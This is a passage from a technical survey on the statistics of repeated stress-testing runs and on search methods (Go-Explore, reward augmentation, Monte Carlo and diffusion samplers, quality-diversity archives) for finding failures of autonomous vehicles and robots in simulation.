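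Even estimators designed for adaptive campaigns have large errors. Lee and Böhme tested three of them on eight programs, with 20 day-long campaigns per program. One gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program and about 2,600 times too low on average. Another was typically 71 times too high, and the third, which used Lee and Böhme's own correction for code that appears together, was typically 33 times too high.

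In a reinforcement-learning validation run, the chance of finding another kind of failure often falls instead, because the solver concentrates on the failure it has already found. In the earlier example, a policy that had settled near 3 had almost no chance of drawing −2 or less. After thousands of nearly identical failures, a Good–Turing estimate based on its simulations would be close to zero. That estimate would be accurate for the next simulation in the same run, but a new run is more likely than not to find the other failure first.

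For questions about what another run might find, each run therefore counts as one observation, however many simulations it contains, so ten runs of 50,000 simulations each give a sample size of ten.

### A few long runs or many short ones

With a fixed total budget, making more runs means making each one shorter. If every simulation had the same chance of finding a failure, the number of runs wouldn't matter. One run of 100,000 simulations would be as likely to miss every failure as ten runs of 10,000 combined.

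How the budget is divided among runs matters because a solver's chance of improving its result changes during a run. A policy-gradient solver needs several batches to learn anything useful, so very short runs waste the budget on this early stage. Later, the solver may settle in a poor local optimum, and running it longer then helps little.

Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a run finds a failure within $t$ simulations. If the engineer restarts after every $t$ simulations, the search needs $1/F(t)$ runs on average, each costing at most $t$. The expected cost is therefore at most

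$$\frac{t}{F(t)},$$

and a good restart time makes this ratio small. The next table uses invented success rates and a total budget of 100,000 simulations.

| Simulations per run | Chance that one run succeeds | Runs | Chance that at least one succeeds | $t/F(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 20 | 99% | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 10 | 97% | 33,000 |
| 50,000 | 40% | 2 | 64% | 125,000 |
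| 100,000 | 42% | 1 | 42% | 238,000 |

The longest run is more likely to succeed than any other single run, but it is the worst use of the budget. Dividing the budget into 100 runs makes each run too short.

The competition results for ForeSee suggest that early restarts could help a real solver. On the engine-speed requirement, ForeSee failed in three of ten runs. The seven successful runs took a median of 25 simulations, so four of the ten runs succeeded within 25. Restarting every 25 simulations would allow 60 attempts within the limit of 1,500. Even if each attempt had only a 12 percent chance of success, the low end of the 95 percent interval for four out of ten, all 60 would fail in fewer than one in 2,000 searches.

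Usually the engineer doesn't know $F(t)$. For this case, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a universal sequence of run lengths in 1993:

$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$$

The numbers are multiples of a unit that the engineer chooses. With a unit of 1,000 simulations, the first 31 runs use 80,000 simulations. There are 16 runs of 1,000, eight of 2,000, four of 4,000, two of 8,000 and one of 16,000, so each length gets 16,000 simulations. Whatever the best length is, a fair share of the simulations soon go to runs close to that length.

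The universal sequence also spends time on the other lengths, whose number grows slowly with the total budget. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) restates the guarantee that the sequence has an expected time of at most a constant times $\ell^* \log \ell^*$, where $\ell^*$ is the shortest expected time achievable with full knowledge of the distribution.

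This guarantee applies to algorithms whose running time is random but that can always verify a correct answer. Falsification fits that description if the simulator is deterministic, because a violation is easy to recognise. The search for the most likely failure doesn't fit, because a solver can't verify that it has found the global optimum. Short runs can also end before the solver has refined the failures it found. In the easy crosswalk scenario, the deep solver was still improving after 50,000 simulations, so cutting its runs short would probably have produced more collisions with worse scores.

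To find the best score, the engineer keeps the highest score from all the runs. With 59 runs, there is a 95 percent chance that this score is in the top 5 percent of those the solver can produce with that budget. De Amorim proves that run $r$ beats all earlier ones with probability at most $1/r$, because each of $r$ independent runs is equally likely to be the single best. For the eleventh run, that limit is 9 percent. After ten runs, the engineer would need at least 28 runs in total to expect one more improvement.

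These results compare the solver only with itself. If every run ends near the same local optimum, an eleventh run will rarely improve on the first ten, even though all of them can be far from the most likely failure.

### Comparing two solvers

A comparison between solvers needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from the spread between seeds. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the two solvers' scores across runs, and $\delta$ the smallest difference in average score that matters. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each solver needs about

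$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

runs. Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 percent.

On the straight route, the areas under the curve for MORLOT and random search had standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.20, and their means differed by 0.05. Detecting a true difference of that size would take 278 runs per method. At four hours per run, the comparison would take three months on one computer. A difference of 0.20 would need only 18 runs per method. Deciding in advance how large a difference matters can therefore save a lot of simulation, and may show that the comparison isn't worth making.

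For success rates, we replace each $\sigma^2$ with $p(1-p)$. Distinguishing a solver that succeeds in 65 percent of runs from one that succeeds in 85 percent takes about 70 runs of each. With 20 runs each, 13 and 17 successes give a p-value of 0.27, so equally good solvers would often differ by at least this much.

The formula needs a standard deviation, which usually has to come from a pilot study, and a very small pilot can miss the occasional failed run. Tomilin and colleagues instead chose ten seeds because their confidence intervals narrowed only slowly beyond five. Much of that slowing would appear with any data, because the half-width of an ordinary *t* interval is about 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds, 1.2 with five, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with 20. The slowing therefore doesn't show that the remaining uncertainty is small enough for a particular comparison.

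Scores from validation searches are often lopsided, with many poor runs and a few very good ones, so a test that assumes a normal distribution can mislead. In their guide to statistical tests for randomized algorithms in software engineering, Arcuri and Briand recommend the Mann–Whitney U test for scores. This test ranks the runs of both solvers together and checks whether one solver's runs tend to rank higher. For success-or-failure outcomes, they recommend Fisher's exact test, which gave the p-value of 0.27 above.

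A p-value doesn't show how large a difference is, so they also recommend reporting the Vargha–Delaney effect size. This is the probability that a random run of one solver beats a random run of the other, with ties counted as half. If one solver's runs score 3, 5 and 9 and the other's score 2, 4 and 6, the first solver wins six of the nine pairs, so the effect size is 0.67. A value of 0.5 would mean the solvers are equally good.

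No statistical test can correct for an unfair experimental design. De Amorim points out that a method with too few restarts is a weak baseline, so almost any competitor looks good against it. Both solvers should get the same total budget, including the simulations used for tuning. If one solver's result is the best of ten runs, the other's should be too.

### What to report

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes using these estimates in certification. Security assessors would estimate the chance that an attacker with similar resources finds something they missed. The certification company would set limits on this residual risk, and the certificate would state the conditions under which its guarantees hold. The proposal is for fuzz testing, but an assessor of a validation search could ask for the same kind of information.

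A reader can calculate most of the quantities in this section if the engineer reports:

- the number of runs, including any that crashed or that the engineer abandoned
- the seed of each run, with the versions and settings of the solver, the simulator and the system under test
- the budget of each run in simulations, the rule for ending it early, and the number of simulations used for tuning
- the outcome of every run, with its score, its list of disturbances and the number of simulations before the first failure, or a statement that it found none
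- the rule for grouping failures into kinds, and whether the engineer chose it before seeing the results

The seeds alone aren't enough to reproduce a result in a nondeterministic simulator, so the report should also include how often each stored failure recurs on replay.

Suppose an engineer reports 20 independent runs of 50,000 simulations each. Eleven runs found a failure involving a pedestrian who darts forward, five found one involving an error in measured position, one found one involving an error in measured velocity, and three found no failure. Only one outcome appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next run produces a new outcome is 1/20, or 5 percent. The Bayesian formula gives 5.3 percent, counting "no failure" as one of four outcomes. Both estimates require the outcome counts, so a reader could not calculate them from a report of only the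 highest-scoring collision.

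## Search methods that depend less on one run's luck

Repeating a search with new seeds gives more chances to find a failure but doesn't change the search itself. Researchers have also changed how the solver explores, what it is rewarded for, and whether it looks for a single best failure. These changes may help each run find more failures or make results more consistent across runs.

A solver that finds more kinds of failure per run can still find different ones each time. Suppose a system has ten kinds of failure, all equally easy to find, and a better solver finds four of them per run instead of two. On average, two runs then share 1.6 kinds instead of 0.4, but each still misses 60 percent of the kinds the other finds. Runs can also agree for a bad reason, such as a misleading heuristic that leads them all to the same unlikely failure.

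### Explore first, refine afterwards

Go-Explore splits the search into two stages. The exploration stage keeps an archive of *cells*. In the version by Koren and Kochenderfer, a cell stands for one time step and a rounded version of the disturbance at that step, and it stores the list of disturbances that led there. The solver repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell at random, favouring cells with a high estimated value and cells it has seldom used.
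2. It replays the stored list, which brings a deterministic simulator back to the same state.
3. It continues from there with uniformly drawn disturbances.
4. It adds every new cell to the archive. If it reaches an old cell with a better score, it replaces the stored list.

Returning to saved points helps most in long simulations. Suppose a collision needs five unlikely disturbances in a row, each with a 1 percent chance. A random search that always starts from the beginning needs ten billion tries on average. If it could save each success and continue from there, it would need about 500. Go-Explore needs more tries than that because its saved cells aren't labeled by whether they lead to a collision.

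The bonus for neglected cells is moderate. With Koren and Kochenderfer's settings, a new cell that has never served as a starting point gets about three times the weight of an equally valuable cell used once, and about four times the weight of one used a hundred times. (Their formula multiplies this weight by the cell's estimated value. Since the rewards are zero or negative, that would favour the worst cells if taken literally, so the program presumably rescales the values.)

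The archive keeps many different disturbances, but not necessarily different kinds of failure. Suppose a pedestrian has darted forward in one simulation, and the car has misjudged the pedestrian's position in another. If the two simulations' latest disturbances are similar, both simulations belong to the same cell, and the archive keeps only the better-scoring one.

The refinement stage uses the backward algorithm. It first trains a policy from a point near the end of a known failure, where a few steps are enough to cause the collision. It then moves the starting point a little earlier and trains again, repeating this until the policy starts from the beginning.

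Starting the search near the end of a known failure makes it easier to find a more likely version of that failure. In an ordinary search, most trajectories end safely, so the penalty for a safe ending dominates the updates. Near the end of a known failure, most trajectories may end in a collision and avoid the penalty. Differences in likelihood then determine which of them the policy learns to repeat.

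Backward retraining rarely leads to another kind of failure because it starts partway through a known one. If the pedestrian darted into the road at step 20, training from step 40 can't produce a collision that depends on a sensor error at step 10. By the time the starting point reaches step 0, the policy has practised one collision many times, and the range of what it samples may have narrowed around that collision. Lipkis and Agogino describe backward retraining as a way to perfect existing failures.

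In a comparison of solvers rather than seeds, refinement brought two solvers to nearly the same score in the easy crosswalk scenario but left a gap in the medium one. Refinement may therefore reduce the spread between runs that have found similar collisions, but the result still depends on the failure it starts from.

### From a cheap simulator to a detailed one

The backward algorithm can also start from a failure found in a different simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first search a low-fidelity simulator and then adapt the failure to a high-fidelity simulator. Training starts ten steps before the end of the failure trajectory and moves back four steps whenever a batch contains a failure. If a starting point yields no failure within a set number of batches, the algorithm moves back anyway. After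 five such moves in a row, it rejects the original failure as a product of the low-fidelity simulator.

They tested this on the crosswalk with four artificial differences between the simulators, and compared each case with a search that used only the detailed simulator. They also tried starting the second stage with the neural network they had trained in the less detailed simulator.

| Cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, new network | Detailed steps, reused network |
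|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps five times as long | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| State rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter on sensor noise | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
| No simulated laser sensor | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible |

Transfer with a new network needed 4.7 to 44 percent as many steps in the detailed simulator as the direct search did. These percentages exclude steps in the less detailed simulator. In the first case, the two stages together took 45,360 steps, slightly more than the direct search, so transfer with a new network saves no computation there if a long time step takes as much computation as a short one. In the third case, it saves computation only if a step in the less detailed simulator takes less than about 23 percent of the computation of a step in the detailed one.

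Using fewer detailed steps saves more time with an industrial simulator. Koren and colleagues also found a failure in NVIDIA's DriveSim after 4,060 detailed steps, which took ten hours. They did not run a direct search for comparison, but at that speed 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

Reusing the network was faster in every case for which the table gives a figure. In several other cases, the reused network found no failure but a new one did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the range the reused network sampled from had already become too narrow. They suggest trying the reused network first and starting again with a new one if it finds no failure.

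In all four cases, the transferred failures were also more likely than those from the direct search, but Koren and colleagues do not report repeating the runs with different random seeds. The direct search needed only about eight or nine batches in three of the cases, so finding a failure one batch earlier or later would noticeably change the comparison.

Repeated transfers would probably give similar results if they all started from the same failure in the simpler simulator. To learn how much the search varies, the engineer would have to repeat the search in the simpler simulator too. Even then, all the runs could miss the same failure. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the detailed simulator may have no close counterpart in the simpler one, and that starting from the simpler simulator's failures could make these harder to find.

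### Rewards for a different failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) describes two problems with the standard reward. The search tends to find collisions the car could not have avoided, and it tends to find the same types of collision repeatedly. Lipkis and Agogino attribute the repetition to the objective, because with enough training the highest-scoring failures are all small variations of the best one, whichever solver is used.

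To find avoidable collisions, Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that defines safe distances and how a driver should respond when a distance becomes unsafe. A collision counted as a failure only if the car had broken the rules for more than a chosen share of the time steps. This share also replaced the miss distance in the heuristic. (The printed formula subtracts it, which would discourage rule-breaking, so the sign is probably a mistake.)

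They trained a policy-gradient solver with each reward and drew 1,000 trajectories from each trained policy. With the standard reward, most collisions were not the car's fault. With the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point before every collision, and usually for more than 25 percent of the simulation.

A test of an autonomous passenger ferry in Trondheim led to a similar change. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel found that most failures were other vessels hitting the ferry while it stood still, so they counted a collision only if the ferry was moving. This kind of change removes failures that the engineer has already seen and considers uninformative, but the search can still concentrate on one kind of remaining failure.

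Corso and colleagues address the repetition directly with a reward for difference. When a trajectory $\tau$ ends in a failure, the solver receives

$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} D(\tau,\tau_i), \qquad D(\tau,\tau_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left\lVert c_j - c_j^{(i)}\right\rVert.$$

Here $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_\mu$ are the best failures found so far, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the reward. To compare two paths, the method divides each into $n$ segments and finds the centre of each segment, $c_j$ for the new path and $c_j^{(i)}$ for the old one. $D$ is the average distance between matching centres.

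They tested this reward with two cars approaching a crosswalk and a pedestrian on either side. Tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned 25 failures.

| Kind of failure | Standard reward | Reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

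The gain matters because both new kinds point to possible weaknesses in the driving software. But averaging the distances doesn't always favour new kinds over repeats. Suppose a search has found 24 failures with identical paths and one whose path is 10 metres away. Repeating the rare failure exactly gives an average distance of 9.6 metres, while a new kind that lies 5 metres from both gives 5 metres. Using the distance to the nearest earlier failure would fix this, since an exact copy would then have a distance of zero.

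The measure also compares only paths, so it cannot distinguish a collision caused by an error in measured position from one caused by an error in measured velocity if the car and the pedestrian move the same way. Because the reward competes with likelihood, the highest-scoring failure may no longer be the most likely one.

A reward that depends on earlier failures may help each run find more kinds of failure, but the results won't necessarily vary less between runs, because a chance discovery near the start can redirect the rest of the search. Corso and colleagues published one set of results per reward, which can't show how large this effect is.

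### Learning from people's judgements

The danger classifier in the highway study by Du and Driggs-Campbell is a neural network trained on labelled states from random simulations and earlier searches. For each state, it makes several predictions, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The solver's reward before the end of the simulation is

$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h(s),$$

where $h(s)$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead and $\beta$ is a constant that brings the two parts to a similar size. When the predictions disagree, the distance counts for more. However, a prediction between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the classifier always keeps at least three quarters of the weight, even when its predictions disagree completely.

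Du and Driggs-Campbell also tried a reward that didn't need human labels. It was large when the driving controller's rating for its best action was far above its average rating across actions. This raised the share of rule violations only slightly. A car boxed in by traffic may have only one good action, and so produce a large reward, without being in danger. If a crash is imminent, all its actions may look equally bad, which would make the reward small.

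The classifier led the search to more dangerous driving, and the failures varied more in how much of each trajectory people considered dangerous, which is not the same as finding more kinds of failure. The classifier may also miss dangers absent from the labelled examples, and every run that uses it would then share that weakness. Du and Driggs-Campbell compared distributions of failures under each reward, not repeated searches with different seeds.

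### Sampling failures instead of maximising likelihood

The methods so far still look for high-scoring failures. A sampler instead tries to return failures in the proportions in which they would occur. If $p(x)$ is the density of a list of disturbances, the target is

$$p^\star(x) \propto \begin{cases} p(x) & \text{if } x \text{ causes a failure} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the earlier example with failures at −2 or below and at 3 or above, 94 percent of sampled failures should come from the left and 6 percent from the right. If two perfect samplers each drew 1,000 failures, each would get about 944 from the left, give or take about seven, so their runs would agree closely and include both kinds of failure.

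In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which produces a chain of samples, each reached from the one before. The method treats the current sample like a ball on a landscape where likely failures are valleys. It gives the ball a random push, follows its motion using the slope of the landscape, and records where it ends up.

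Safe trajectories have zero density, so they provide no gradient to guide the sampler toward a failure. Delecki and colleagues therefore give safe trajectories a small density that falls with distance from failure, following a Gaussian with variance $\epsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.1. Some samples are then safe, but the sampler can move from safe trajectories to failures.

A single chain can still miss a separate group of failures. In the one-disturbance example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the density at 0.5, halfway between the two failures, is about two trillionths of the density at 3. To cross from 3 to −2, the ball would need a push of more than seven standard deviations. In practice, a chain that starts near 3 will stay there, although 94 percent of failures are near −2.

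Delecki and colleagues used 10 to 30 chains from different starting points. This makes it more likely that at least one chain reaches each group, but it may not give the correct proportions, because chains that can't cross between groups are much like independent restarts. If ten chains start from random draws in the example, about three will settle in the right-hand group and supply about 30 percent of the samples, instead of the correct 6 percent.

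They compared the method with random simulation on three problems.

| Problem | Failures among samples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Failures among samples, random simulation | Ratio of failures found per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 98% | 0.3% | 6.7 |
| Car and pedestrian at a crosswalk | 78% | 0.05% | 9.2 |
| Landing a spacecraft on the Moon | 16% | 0.003% | 2.4 |

The figures in the last column are more modest because each sample takes longer to compute. At the crosswalk, the method found collisions with a mixture of sensor errors and sideways movements by the pedestrian, while random simulation and another sampler found only collisions due to sensor errors. One run therefore found more kinds of collision, but Delecki and colleagues didn't report how much the results differed between repeated sets of chains. The method also needs the gradient of the whole simulation,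 including the software under test, so it can't be used on a compiled program such as the version of ACAS X that Lee and colleagues tested.

### A sampler tested over five seeds

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that works without slopes. It trains a diffusion model to generate lists of disturbances. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples by removing the noise in small steps. The network also receives a target robustness, so it can learn to produce disturbances that bring the system closer to failure.

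Training starts with random draws from the disturbance model. The method simulates them and sets a threshold at the 30th or 50th percentile of their robustness values, depending on the problem. It trains the network on all samples so far that fall below the threshold, then draws new samples and lowers the threshold. It repeats these steps until the threshold reaches the robustness value that counts as failure.

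Delecki and colleagues compared this method with the cross-entropy method and with adaptive stress testing that used proximal policy optimization. Each method had five seeds and the same number of simulations. After training, they drew 1,000 samples from each method and compared them with 1,000 failures from random simulation. They counted a random failure as covered if at least one of the method's samples was close to it. The next table gives the means and spreads for a lunar lander and for an F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system.

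| System and method | Samples that fail | Failures covered |
|---|---|---|
| Lander, diffusion | 66.7 ± 7.1% | 87.6 ± 4.3% |
| Lander, adaptive stress testing | 91.2 ± 6.5% | 3.1 ± 1.6% |
| F-16, diffusion | 68.7 ± 3.5% | 98.1 ± 0.5% |
| F-16, cross-entropy method | 42.4 ± 41.1% | 34.1 ± 35.9% |
| F-16, adaptive stress testing | 41.0 ± 48.9% | 0.2 ± 0.3% |

The F-16 results are rare direct evidence of how much adaptive stress testing varies between seeds. A spread of 48.9 points is almost the largest possible for percentages that average 41. Delecki and colleagues don't list the individual runs, but the spread is consistent with two runs in which nearly every sample failed and three in which hardly any did. The diffusion model's results varied much less between runs.

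On the lander, the share of samples that failed varied by about the same amount for both methods. Adaptive stress testing reliably produced failures, but each run covered only about 3 percent of the random failures. Two runs could have covered the same failures or entirely different ones.

High coverage guarantees that runs overlap. If two runs each cover 98.1 percent of the same 1,000 failures, each misses 1.9 percent, so they have at least 96.2 percent of the failures in common. The same calculation gives at least 75 percent for the lander. By this measure, repeated diffusion runs overlap more, and each run also finds more failures.

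The comparison favours a sampler because adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure rather than coverage. The F-16 result doesn't show that the diffusion model can find separate groups of disturbances, because Delecki and colleagues identified only one group in that problem. They identified two in the lander problem, which made the lander steer off course through steady errors in its measured position and tilt.

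This check could also miss a very rare kind of failure. A kind that makes up one in 1,000 failures has a 37 percent chance of not appearing among the 1,000 random failures. Collecting even that many took two billion simulations for the lander, or about 520 days on one processor core.

The diffusion model can miss a group for the same reason as subset simulation. Suppose a pedestrian causes a collision by waiting until the car has committed to a turn. If the pedestrian stays far from the car in every unsuccessful attempt at this, those attempts rank among the safer half and drop out of the training data. The model then learns from other trajectories, and every seed may miss the same collision.

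Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a diffusion model that generates failures at a four-way intersection from any initial traffic state. In their experiments, the model generated a wide variety of failures. Such a model could remove the need to run a new search for each initial state, but all its results would depend on the same training run.

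### An archive of different failures

Quality-diversity search keeps the best solution it finds for each kind of behaviour. The engineer chooses one or more measures of behaviour and divides their possible values into cells, each of which holds one solution (*QD-MAPPER*, 2024). A common version, MAP-Elites, takes a stored solution, changes it slightly and simulates the result. It then places the new solution in the matching cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse one.

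For the crosswalk, the measures might be the pedestrian's largest acceleration and the largest sensor error. With ten ranges for each, the archive would have 100 cells. A collision caused by a darting pedestrian and one caused by a sensor error would belong to different cells, so neither could replace the other. In Go-Explore's archive, the cells instead depend on the time step and the latest disturbance.

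*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) uses MAP-Elites to test robots that infer what a human operator is trying to do. MAP-Elites searched the space of scenarios more effectively than random simulation or ordinary optimization. Some of the failures it found confirmed earlier theory, and others were surprising.

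The measures determine which differences the search preserves. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) suggests measuring how strongly a robot believes in a wrong goal. With this measure, the archive can hold both failures where the robot misunderstood the person and failures where it understood correctly. At the crosswalk, an archive that measures only the size of the sensor error would still mix errors in position with errors in velocity. Adding measures solves this but soon creates too many cells to fill, since six measures with ten ranges each make a million cells.

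An archive at least makes the overlap between runs easy to calculate. If one run fills 40 cells, another fills 50, and 30 of those cells are the same, then both runs filled half of the 60 cells found in total. Two runs may still fill the same cell with different failures, and either failure may be only a local optimum within that cell.

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses MAP-Elites to map the failures of language models, with 15,000 iterations per model. It tracks how quickly the search fills the map's cells and whether the variety of failures levels off. But it doesn't use reinforcement learning, and it tests language models rather than agents built on them, so it doesn't show whether testers trained with reinforcement learning also keep finding the same few failures in such agents.

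### Recent tests in driving and robotics

Work from 2026 often combines a method that looks for new failures with one that explores around known ones. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) does this for driving scenarios. It uses adaptive random testing, which spreads test cases widely, to choose starting points, then uses Stein variational gradient descent to make a group of scenarios more dangerous while keeping them different from one another.

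Without adaptive random testing, the scenarios still covered much of the map, but the distance between their parameters fell to about the level of random search. This fits the researchers' expectation that the gradient method mainly explores kinds of failure that another component has already found. Keeping scenarios apart therefore doesn't guarantee they will reach separate groups.

*Dynasto* (2026) combines a reinforcement-learned tester with a search over initial conditions, such as where the vehicles start. Adding this search revealed about 22 percent more clusters of failures. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and alters the best candidates, found slightly more clusters than choosing initial conditions at random, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the gain may therefore come from trying different starting conditions. For each driving system, about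 200 unique failures formed only about 12 patterns, so the number of failures greatly overstated their variety.

*DreamTest* (2026) uses learned models of a simulation to choose tests. In one test on DonkeyCar, a simulated small self-driving car, a genetic algorithm did much worse than ranking the candidates with the same models. Each search could check 50 candidates in the real simulator. The genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures per run on average, but 33.0 of them were exact replays, and the remaining 3.8 formed 1.1 clusters. Ranking produced 12.2 novel failures in 4.8 clusters.

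Less accurate models helped the genetic algorithm cover more clusters. *DreamTest* attributes this to their inconsistent predictions, which helped the search leave areas full of known failures. A more accurate model can therefore make a local search more repetitive. Ranking found more clusters per run on average, but the averages don't show whether two runs found the same ones.
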